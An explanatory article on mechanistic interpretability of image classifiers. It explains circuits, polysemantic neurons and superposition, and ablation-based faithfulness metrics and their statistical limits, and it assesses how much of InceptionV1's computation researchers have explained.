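# Unexplained residual computation in vision circuits and how to quantify it

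## What is a vision circuit, and what is left over when one is found?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "digital clock". Engineers specify only how the network learns, and training produces millions of numbers with no labels to explain them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from those numbers what the network computes. In vision, much of this work consists of finding *circuits*, which are sets of parts whose job a person can state and which seem to account for some piece of the network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, counts a programme of circuit studies on one image classifier, begun in 2020, among the field's modern foundations.

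A circuit is only part of a network, and the rest of the network still computes something. This *residual computation* matters because an explanation that omits it may fail on the inputs one cares about. For example, a circuit can match the classifier on thousands of ordinary photographs but give a different output on the one misclassified photograph that prompted the question.

### From pixels to logits

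A colour photograph enters a convolutional network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of *weights*. The network slides each filter across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero, a step known as ReLU. The results from all positions form a new grid called a *channel*, and the number at each position is the channel's activation there. Interpretability papers often call a channel a neuron.

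Filters in one layer take the previous layer's channels as input, so a 5×5 filter has 25 weights for each input channel. InceptionV1, the 2014 Google network that the circuits programme studied, has around 10,000 neurons. The last layer turns the final activations into one score per class, called the *logit*, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The *margin* is the difference between the two highest logits.

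Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 4.0 for dog, 3.2 for cat and 0.5 for car. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02. *Accuracy* is the share of test images on which the correct class has the highest logit. *Loss* is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, averaged over images. For this photograph, the negative logarithm is 0.39. If the gap between the dog and cat logits shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1, the loss rises but the accuracy stays the same, because dog still has the highest logit.

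Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches. Their components are attention heads, which move information between patches, and MLP blocks, which process each patch separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. This stream carries everything, whether or not it is understood, so it is different from the residual that an explanation leaves over.

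### Features, circuits and ablation

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that started the circuits programme, defines a feature as a single number computed from the input. In practice, a feature is a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons, and often just one neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

Their simplest example is the curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. These neurons detect curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to its own orientation. Most of their input comes from cruder curve and line detectors one layer earlier. An early curve detector connects to a later one of the same orientation through 25 weights. The strong positive weights trace out the shape of a curve, and the weights around them are slightly negative or near zero.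 Early detectors of the opposite orientation connect to the later neuron through negative weights. A person can therefore tell from the weights that the later neuron adds up evidence for its curve at each point along the curve's length, and that evidence for the opposite orientation suppresses it.

The dog-head circuit is longer, spanning four layers. One pathway detects dog heads facing left, a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons take input from both, so they respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues remark that the network could have managed with a much cruder detector that responds to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

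The evidence that these readings are right is unusually good for curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and its curve neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The comparison used synthetic curves, not photographs.

More recent work defines circuits more formally and doesn't require that anyone understand them. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them, and defines a circuit as any subset of the edges. The circuit is *faithful* for a task if the full model's performance exceeds the circuit's by no more than a chosen tolerance ε. A search algorithm can therefore return a faithful subset of edges that no person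 can describe, whereas the curve circuit was called a circuit because people could describe it.

To test faithfulness, researchers run the network on the circuit alone by *ablating* the activations outside it, which means replacing them so that they no longer carry their usual information. The replacement can be zero, an average, or a value from another image. Żukowska and colleagues take the replacement from a copy of the same photograph with the object cut out and the gap painted over, while *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses median values across the dataset. The choice affects the faithfulness score, as the next section explains.

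Ablation can also remove one part at a time, and average accuracy can hide the damage this does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single unit from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but severely reduced accuracy on a few of the classes.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

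The examples above depend on neurons that each do one job, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports a channel in ResNet-50, another widely used classifier, that responds to digital clocks and to cauliflower. Different sets of earlier channels drive the two responses, which suggests that two separate detectors share one output, rather than that the channel detects some subtle likeness between clocks and cauliflower. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 pairs of meanings.

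The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels below and windows above. The next layer spreads the car signal across several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in one. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons for more important work. Superposition is possible because an n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

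When feature directions overlap, they interfere, so a readout of one feature also picks up the others that are active on the same image. In an extreme case, two features share a single number. Suppose a dog pushes the number up and a car pushes it down. A later unit that keeps only positive values then detects dogs, and one that keeps only negative values detects cars. This fails only when both appear together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that as two such features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both with error approaching zero, while any purely linear readout misses at least half the variance of each.

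A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. A network could store its features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with individual neurons, and the neurons would look just as mixed as they do under superposition. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much superposition and this misalignment each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses.

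Whatever the cause, a mixed neuron makes it hard to draw the boundary of a circuit. If a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, keeping it for its dog response also keeps the car response, and removing it removes both. Selecting connections instead of whole neurons helps, as does splitting the neuron into separate features, though each way of splitting it leaves something unexplained. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations mainly into two single-curve features and one remaining double-curve feature, which shrank when Gorton enforced greater sparsity. The rewriting is approximate, so it adds its own reconstruction error to whatever was already unexplained.

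Hesse and colleagues avoid that error by editing weights. They split a channel into two, one per concept, and add a third channel to correct for the connections that belong clearly to neither. On images of the two classes concerned, this third channel's activation averaged close to 0% of the original's, and they conclude that it may not need explaining. This result is reassuring for those two classes, but it has not been tested on others. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does without the extra channel. It would split a neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans into three subunits whose activations sum exactly to the original's. But where no concept clearly dominates an incoming weight, the method divides that weight equally among the subunits, so they still contain the ambiguous part of the computation.

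### The residual as a quantity

Let f(x) be the list of logits that the full model gives for an image x, and let f_C(x) be the list it gives when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. The residual is

r(x) = f(x) − f_C(x),

with one entry per class. Its effect on a prediction depends on the margin. In this invented example the residual is the same for two photographs:

| | Dog | Cat | Car | Prediction |
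|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1, circuit | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | dog |
| Photograph 2, circuit | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | dog |
| Residual for both | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 | |
| Photograph 1, full model | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 | dog |
| Photograph 2, full model | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.9 | cat |

The residual raises cat relative to dog by 1.3. On photograph 1, the circuit favors dog by 4.0, so the prediction stays the same. On photograph 2, the margin is only 0.8, so the prediction flips to cat. In general, the circuit's top class t remains on top in the full model exactly when its lead over every other class j, in the circuit's logits, is greater than r_j − r_t, where r_j is the residual's entry for class j. Only differences between these entries matter, so a residual of +5 on every logit, though large, would change neither the prediction nor the probabilities.

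If both photographs show dogs, the full model misclassifies photograph 2 as a cat, while the circuit classifies it correctly. Studying the circuit will not explain the full model's error, because the circuit does not reproduce it.

The residual also includes effects that the discarded parts would not produce on their own. Suppose a neuron receives +2 through the weights in the circuit and −3 through the weights outside it. In the full network the total is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The outside weights alone would give −3, which ReLU also turns into 0. But removing them leaves only the +2, so the neuron's output rises from 0 to 2. Much of the residual may come from discarded weights suppressing activity in this way.

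Each value of r(x) is also specific to one image. Researchers can compute it on any number of test images, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that the usual methods of finding circuits give no provable guarantee over a continuous range of inputs. A small residual on a photograph does not by itself rule out a large one on a slightly altered copy.

### What "unexplained" can mean

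Researchers use the word "residual" for at least three different things. The simplest is a component that nobody has interpreted. The circuits team tried and failed to categorise one neuron in the second layer of InceptionV1, which Gorton's autoencoder later broke into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and more complex edge patterns. A later section covers how many such neurons remain.

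An interpreted component can also contain small weights that remain unexplained. The curve detectors have a label and a convincing explanation of their large weights, but Olah and colleagues acknowledge "a long tail of smaller connections to other features" and say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. Each small weight may contribute almost nothing, but a great many of them feed the same sum, so their combined effect could matter.

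A component's weak activations can also remain unexplained even when its strong ones make sense. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines one curve neuron and finds that it fires in just 11% of cases, usually very weakly. When it fires strongly, the image reliably contains a curve of the right orientation. It fires weakly for flatter or badly oriented curves, but also for images in which a human labeller saw no curve. The name "curve detector" is therefore accurate for the rare strong responses but less certain for the more common weak ones.

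These leftovers can overlap, since small weights may well cause some of the weak activations, but they do not all contribute to r(x). If a researcher defines the circuit C as a list of whole channels, and keeps every activation and every weight between them, then C includes the small weights and weak activations of those channels, and r(x) measures only the channels left out. If C is a list of individual weights, the small ones are left out and their effect enters r(x). Weak activations enter only if the researcher also sets activations below some threshold to zero. A channel-level circuit can therefore have a residual close to zero while much of what its own channels compute remains unexplained.

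## How is the share of performance that survives measured?

The residual r(x) is a separate list of numbers for every image, so researchers usually report one summary figure for a whole test set. The most common is the *recovered share*, which places the circuit on a scale running from a network with everything ablated up to the full model. For any measure of performance m,

recovered share = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)),

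where m(C) is the performance of the circuit with everything outside it ablated, m(full) is that of the full model, and m(empty) is that of the model with every component ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods on language models, chose this ratio over a plain difference because it gives 0 and 1 a fixed meaning. At 0 the circuit does no better than the empty network, and at 1 it does as well as the full model. The score can also go above 1, for instance when the discarded parts were hurting performance.

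### One circuit, three scores

Suppose a ten-class classifier gets 92% of its test images right. Its accuracy falls to 10%, the same as guessing, with every component ablated, and to 85% with the circuit alone. The table adds invented losses for the same circuit.

| Measure | Full model | Fully ablated | Circuit | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 10% | 85% | 91.5% |
| Loss | 0.25 | 2.30 | 0.55 | 85.4% |
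| Loss, harsher ablation | 0.25 | 3.50 | 0.55 | 90.8% |

The circuit has 85% accuracy, compared with 92% for the full model and 10% for guessing, so it recovers (85 − 10) / (92 − 10), or 91.5%, of the model's accuracy above chance. But its error rate is 15%, nearly double the model's 8%. The recovery score is high despite this because most of the 82 points in the denominator are easy to gain, even for a mediocre classifier, and they all count toward the circuit's score.

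Measured by loss, the same circuit recovers (0.55 − 2.30) / (0.25 − 2.30), or 85.4%. (Loss falls as performance improves, so both differences are negative and the signs cancel.) The baseline of 2.30 is the loss of a network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth. A harsher ablation might leave the network confidently wrong, with a loss of 3.50, which would raise the recovered share to 90.8% even though the circuit's own loss is still 0.55. In practice, a harsher ablation would probably also raise the circuit's loss, which this example holds fixed to isolate the baseline's effect. Readers can check how much the baseline affects the ratio if a paper also reports the three losses.

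The ratio also doesn't show how much performance an arbitrary circuit of the same size would recover. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of language models, therefore compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of equal size. All 75 of its circuits beat every random set. Żukowska and colleagues also include random pruning as a comparison for their vision transformers, and it seems to take little enough effort to expect with any such result.

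### Agreement with the model

Accuracy rewards a circuit for being right, including on images where the model is wrong. *Agreement* is the share of images on which the circuit and the full model have the same top class, mistakes included:

agreement = (number of images where the top class of f_C(x) equals the top class of f(x)) / n,

where n is the number of test images. Photograph 2 in the previous section, a dog that the full model calls a cat, raises the circuit's accuracy but lowers its agreement.

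Accuracy and agreement can differ widely. If the full model is 92% accurate and the circuit is 85% accurate, they could agree on anywhere from 77% to 93% of images. Agreement is 93% if the circuit repeats all of the model's errors and makes its own on another 7% of images. It is 77% if the circuit and the model never err on the same image. In that case, the circuit is wrong on 15% of images that the model gets right and right on the 8% that the model gets wrong, so it doesn't help explain any of the model's errors. Accuracy and agreement are identical on images that the full model classifies correctly, so they cannot differ in a paper that tests its circuits only on such images.

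Agreement is still all or nothing for each image. The *logit difference*, the correct class's logit minus that of a chosen alternative, varies continuously with the evidence. If the alternative is the runner-up and the model is right, the logit difference equals the margin. Żukowska and colleagues use a logit difference to decide which connections to prune, then score the finished circuit by accuracy so that they don't evaluate it on the same quantity their search optimised.

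Another option is to compare the full lists of probabilities. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which multiplies each of the full model's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the circuit's probability, and adds up the results. It is zero only when the two lists are identical. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide which connections can be removed from a circuit. If the full model gives dog, cat and car probabilities of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, and the circuit gives them 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the divergence is about 0.21. Both rank dog first, and the circuit even has the lower loss if the animal is a dog, but it gives cat only about a quarter of the probability that the full model does.

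Averaging can also hide errors. Suppose the full model has a margin of 3 on each of two photographs, and the circuit has margins of 1 and 5. Both average 3, so the recovered share is 100%, even though the circuit is off by 2 on each photograph. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids this by computing the distance between circuit and model for each input before averaging, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

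### What happens when the circuit is removed

All of the measures so far keep the circuit and ablate the rest. *Completeness* reverses this: a researcher ablates the circuit, keeps everything else, and checks whether the behaviour is gone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it on the same scale as the recovered share, with the circuit's complement in the circuit's place:

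completeness = (m(everything except C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

The ideal score is 0. If the hypothetical classifier falls to 12% accuracy without its circuit, the score is 2 / 82, or about 2%. If it still gets 70%, the score is 73%, which means the unexplained parts can produce most of the performance on their own.

A circuit can be faithful even when much of the model's performance survives its removal. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measured both faithfulness and the effect of removal for 16 circuits of 20 neurons each in a small language model. Fourteen of them reproduced at least 95% of the probability that the full model assigned to its answer. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less of its original value in only 11 cases. For some prompts, much of the probability remained, which suggests that redundant pathways support the same answer.

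Vision circuits show signs of the same redundancy. When Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for one class from different samples of images, two circuits shared only 60% to 80% of their combined connections. They interpreted this as several overlapping subnetworks doing similar work. If they're right, a faithful circuit is one sufficient route to the answer, and the residual may look small only because the network didn't need the other routes for the test images.

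Removing the whole circuit at once is a fairly coarse test. The original definition of completeness for language models compares the circuit and the model after removing the same smaller set of parts from both, over many such sets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) prefers whole-circuit removal because trying too few of these sets can give unreliable results. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) acknowledges that completeness is hard to test.

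### What to put in place of the missing parts

Every formula above depends on what replaces the ablated activations, and there are four common choices.

*Zero ablation* sets an activation to 0. Conmy and colleagues note that the work on curve circuits in InceptionV1 used it. Zero is a normal value for a channel that is inactive on most images. But if a channel's activation always lies between 4 and 6, the next layer has never received a 0 from it and may respond in a way unrelated to the lost information.

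*Mean ablation* replaces the channel's output with its average over a dataset. This keeps what is constant across images and removes what varies, so it suits a channel whose output stays close to 5. It suits a rarely active channel less well. For example, a channel that outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, which it never outputs.

*Resampling* copies the activation from another image, the donor, so the channel really does produce each value. However, two activations copied from different donors may never occur together, and the copied activations also carry information about the donor's content. If the donor shows a cat, evidence for a cat enters the network from outside the circuit. Researchers therefore average over several donors.

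*Inpainted ablation* is resampling in which the donor is the same photograph with the object painted out. The donor contains no rival object and has the same background as the original. Anything the model uses from the background therefore stays in place, whether or not it belongs to the circuit, and the score covers only what the model gets from the object.

Researchers disagree about whether to use resampling or mean ablation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling. On its view, calling a component unimportant means claiming that its activations carry no relevant information about the particular input, and substituting a randomly drawn activation removes exactly that information while keeping the usual range of values. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation for its language models. In early experiments, patching in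 activations from other inputs made good scores much easier to get but produced circuits that seemed unsatisfying on inspection, while mean ablation led to more complete circuits.

### Why images make this harder

A convolutional network needs a number at every position, so part of an image cannot simply be left out the way a word can be left out of a sentence. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when researchers "remove" part of a photograph by blacking it out. They covered patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. When they covered a random half of each image, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was covered, most predictions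 had little to do with the original object. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were covered first.

A standard test of explanations blacks out the image regions that an explanation ranks highest. The better the explanation, the sooner the prediction should change. The test failed on ResNet-50. Explanations made for that network did no better than random ones, because the black squares themselves did more damage than the loss of any particular region.

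Jain and colleagues removed pixels, not internal activations, so their result applies to circuits only by analogy, though the analogy is close. Later layers were trained on activations computed from whole photographs, and setting most of the network's channels to zero gives them inputs unlike any in training. A circuit's low score might then reflect the zeros as much as the missing information. The zeros also make the empty network perform worse, which pushes the recovered share back up, as in the invented example. It's hard to predict which effect is larger.

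Researchers can partly correct this bias when they remove pixels. Jain and colleagues found that dropping patches from a vision transformer's input, instead of painting over them, largely removed the bias. Retraining ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out also helped a lot, but it produces a different network, which is no use for explaining the original. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that a linear correction to the logits reduces the bias without retraining. None of these methods determines what value an ablated channel in the middle of a network should take.

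### Causal scrubbing

Ordinary ablation leaves the activations inside a circuit unchanged, so a high score is no evidence that the researcher understands them. Causal scrubbing also tests the researcher's interpretation by swapping activations inside the circuit whenever it implies that the swap should make no difference.

The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 can illustrate the method, although Redwood Research did not test this circuit. Suppose the hypothesis is that one pathway carries only whether the image has a left-facing dog head, another carries only whether it has a right-facing one, and a later neuron responds if either is present. The researcher picks a photograph of a left-facing dog and starts from the later neuron. The left pathway's activation may come from any other photograph with a left-facing head, whatever the breed or background. The right pathway's activation may come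 from any photograph with no right-facing head. Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis may come from any photograph. The researcher repeats this one layer earlier, drawing new photographs for each pathway, and continues back to the pixels. Finally, they compare the scrubbed network's average performance with the original's.

If the left pathway also carried information about fur colour that later layers used, the swaps would scramble it and performance would drop. The swaps also scramble weak activations that the hypothesis ignores, even those in channels that belong to the circuit, so performance would drop if later layers used them.

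Redwood Research tried this on two small transformers. The first judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced, and the hypothesis made three claims about its attention heads. The score was 88% or 84% with two of the claims and 72% with all three, since each extra claim permits more swaps. (Here 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels, yet another baseline.) The second is a language model with two attention layers, whose *induction heads* were thought to continue repeated phrases by a simple lookup. The score was only 35% for this standard account, which many people had found convincing. An expanded account that let information flow through several extra routes recovered 86%.

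The method has its own limitations. It permits swaps only between inputs that match exactly on the proposed feature, which is awkward for continuous features such as curve orientation. It can't distinguish between features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an incomplete hypothesis. If parts of the model suppress a rule of thumb in cases where it doesn't apply, and the test set contains only cases where it does, leaving those parts out of the hypothesis improves the score.

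A score like 72% is hard to interpret. One of the method's creators later wrote that their biggest regret about the research was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. They would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but they could not tell whether lower scores meant "mostly right" or "useless". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* acknowledges that even its unusually small and readable circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing.

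### How far the choices move the score

The best-known audit of these choices used a language model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested a GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the same circuit but varied the ablation method. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every word position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions specified in the circuit's description. Some combinations of methods gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%.

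The score also depends on whether one averages the percentages or divides the averages. Suppose a full model has margins of 5.0 and 0.5 on two photographs, and the circuit has 4.5 and 0.05. The circuit recovers 90% on one and 10% on the other, so the average of the percentages is 50%. The ratio of the averages is 4.55 / 5.5, or 83%, because the photograph with the large margin counts for more. Miller and colleagues also found a substantial difference for the GPT-2 circuit, but there the average of the percentages was higher. The circuit's scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the denominator of a ratio is close to zero.

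Miller and colleagues argue that most of these choices, including which ablation to use, have no single correct answer. They examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Both circuits are correct for slightly different tasks. The same issue could arise in a vision network if a channel had the same activation on every photograph.

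Later work has made the tests more uniform. Mueller and colleagues fix the replacement inputs for each task and score a search method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of connections to all of them, instead of one favourable size. They also split faithfulness into two scores, one that rewards circuits for good performance and one that penalises any difference from the full model, even when the circuit does better. The second score is the relevant one for the residual, since parts that lower performance are still parts of what the network computes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a research competition that adopted both scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates instability caused by having few examples from instability caused by choices of method. More data can fix only the first kind.

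Uniform tests have not settled whether the scores pick out the right circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits in language models. They scored each circuit by KL divergence and separately measured its behaviour on new prompts, using agreement with the full model for every task but one. Among circuits found by four standard search algorithms, the circuit with the better KL score behaved worse in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Some of these reversals are expected, because a tiny change near a tie can flip an answer while barely affecting the divergence. The effect of the ablation is more worrying, and is clearest in the task that doesn't use agreement, where the model completes a range of years and is right if the end year is later than the start year. Among circuits made by editing a published one, reversals on this task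 affected 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the reversed pairs under zero ablation, the circuit with the better score was about 26 points less accurate on average. However, Geng and colleagues measured that accuracy under resampling, so the 53.4% mainly shows how much the two ablations differ, not which is closer to the truth.

A circuit with a high score may also contain more than one mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed examples from an arithmetic task and a memory task, then searched for a single circuit. It recovered 92% of performance on the arithmetic task and 70% on the memory task. Circuits found on either task alone recovered almost nothing on the other, and most of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in one or both of these single-task circuits.

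### What a test set can establish

If a circuit and the full model agree on all 10,000 test images under a given ablation and measure, how often might they still disagree on other images?

Let p be the unknown rate of disagreement among images from some source, and suppose the n test images are independent random draws from it. The chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean result unlikely, so the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

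(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 10,000 images and no disagreements, the rate is below about 0.03%, or one image in 3,300, at 95% confidence.

If there are some disagreements, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval gives bounds on the true disagreement rate. For k disagreements, the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Ten disagreements in 10,000 images give an estimate of 0.10% and an interval from 0.048% to 0.184%.

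These bounds are decent for common failures but poor for rare ones. If the circuit and the model disagree on one image in a million, the chance that a sample of 10,000 images includes such a case is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. A researcher would need around three million images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A classifier that processes ten million images a day would receive about ten such images in that time.

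The same reasoning can bound the size of the disagreement as well as its frequency. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) derives how many samples this takes. With 59 random inputs, the largest KL divergence in the sample is above the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 fall below that percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. For the 99th percentile, 1,049 inputs are enough if the researcher uses the value 99.5% of the way up the sorted sample.

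All these bounds hold only for the distribution that the test images came from. Testing on ten thousand ordinary photographs of dogs doesn't limit the disagreement rate for dogs in fog or for deliberately altered photographs. Filtering the test set narrows the bound's scope further. Żukowska and colleagues extract each class circuit from 128 images that the full model classifies correctly. A perfect score on 128 new images chosen the same way would allow a disagreement rate of up to 2.3% on such images, and would not limit the rate on images that the model gets wrong.

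The draws also have to be independent, and the circuit must not have been chosen on the same images. Ten thousand frames from a few videos provide far fewer independent samples than 10,000 photographs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso faced a similar problem when they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 donors to get a million pairs, and they counted these as only 1,000 independent samples in their confidence calculation.

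### Searching for disagreement

To search for rare failures in three language-model circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ranked their million pairs by KL divergence and read the worst. For the GPT-2 circuit that Miller and colleagues retested, the mean divergence was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. Many of the worst sentences were about giving someone a kiss or a necklace. Perhaps some part of the model outside the circuit becomes active only in romantic contexts, which an average over all sentences would hide. For another circuit, which predicts the next item in a piece of code documentation, seven of the ten worst cases shared the same donor, so the choice of replacement was at least partly responsible. The third circuit, which completes a range of years, had the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

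This kind of search still depends on what the sample happens to contain. With images it's possible to go further, because pixels can change by small amounts and the residual has a gradient. Suppose the circuit and the model both call a photograph a dog. The researcher picks a rival class, say cat, and computes how each pixel affects r_cat − r_dog, the amount by which the discarded parts favour cat over dog. They nudge every pixel in the direction that increases it, keep the total change within a set limit, and repeat. If the full model's answer flips to cat while the circuit's answer remains dog, they have found an image whose classification the circuit can't explain. The replacement activations should stay fixed throughout, or the search may exploit a strange donor instead of the photograph. (Pessimal ablation, which a later section covers, leaves the image alone and searches over the replacement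 activations.)

One such image proves that the circuit and the model can disagree within that limit, but not that they often do, since the altered photograph may be unlike anything a camera would produce. A failed search doesn't prove that they always agree within it, because the gradient search may have got stuck, and a different starting point or rival class might have succeeded. So the largest disagreement a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, and an upper bound requires a proof that covers every image within the limit.

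## How much of InceptionV1 has been explained?

InceptionV1 is the vision model that interpretability researchers have studied most closely, but apparently nobody has scored it on the scales in the previous section. Researchers have counted the neurons they understand, copied one circuit by hand and found several newer ways to divide the network into features. None of this work gives a figure for how much accuracy the network would keep with only the understood parts.

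### The 2020 count

In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Chris Olah reported that the circuits team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. Early vision means the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons, so the team understood about 845 of them and lacked a good explanation for some 210. The other 2,150 or so understood neurons must be in later layers, where the network tells one breed of dog from another, and they make up only about 24% of the neurons there.

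"Quite well" probably covers neurons studied in very different amounts of detail. The team sorted the early neurons into families, such as curves and colour contrast. They wrote whole articles about a few neurons but spent only a few minutes on many others, and they regarded some of the families as little more than convenient groupings.

Olah illustrates a careful check with a neuron that seems to detect dog heads. The photographs that excite it most contain dog heads, but they would also excite a neuron that detects only snouts or only head fur. To separate these possibilities, the team used gradient descent to create an image that excites the neuron as much as possible. The image had a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which supports the original label. But this method examines only the neuron's strongest responses.

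Olah also said that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and challenged the field to fully understand one, with InceptionV1 as the obvious target. The talk does not define what would count as success. It describes two steps, understanding every neuron correctly and then understanding the weights between them, and the count of 3,000 measures progress only on the first.

### Why 30% of the neurons is not 30% of the accuracy

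Suppose a network has two neurons that help it recognise dogs, and researchers understand only one of them. If either neuron is enough to recognise a dog, the understood one recovers 100% of the performance. If the network needs both, say because one detects eyes and the other snouts, the understood neuron may recover none of the performance. Researchers understand 50% of the neurons in both cases.

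Depth makes the problem worse, because a neuron's output depends on the neurons before it. If 80% of the neurons in each of five layers are understood, the chance that five neurons picked at random, one from each layer, are all understood is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance is probably higher for real pathways in early vision, because the families of neurons studied there feed one another. In the later layers, where coverage is about 24%, long pathways made only of understood neurons could be rare.

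One could still ablate the other 7,000 or so neurons and measure the remaining network's accuracy. It would probably be low, and even high accuracy would depend partly on the 3,000 neurons' small weights and weak activations, which nobody had explained.

The talk includes one test of behaviour, in which the team removed a neuron that detects right-facing heads and necks, and the network misclassified animals facing right. This is good evidence that the neuron matters for those images, though we can infer little from it about how much the unexplained neurons contribute to the same answers.

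### Writing the curve detectors by hand

A researcher who really understands a circuit should be able to build it. *Curve Circuits* attempts this for the ten curve detectors in the fifth layer, whose inputs it traces back to the pixels:

1. The first layer detects edges, with each filter responding to an edge at a particular angle and position.
2. The second layer pools filters of similar orientation, so its neurons depend less on an edge's exact position or on which side is darker.
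3. The third layer joins these responses into lines and very small curves.
4. The fourth layer assembles lines into early curve detectors.
5. The fifth layer combines lines and early curves into the final detectors.

From the third layer on, the weights follow much the same rule as those between early and later curve detectors. Each detector has positive weights to smaller pieces that would lie along its preferred shape. For example, an arch detector has positive weights to horizontal lines at the top of the arch and slanted lines down its sides. A detector for the same arch on its side uses the same pattern, rotated. The whole circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but this symmetry reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of 1,000.

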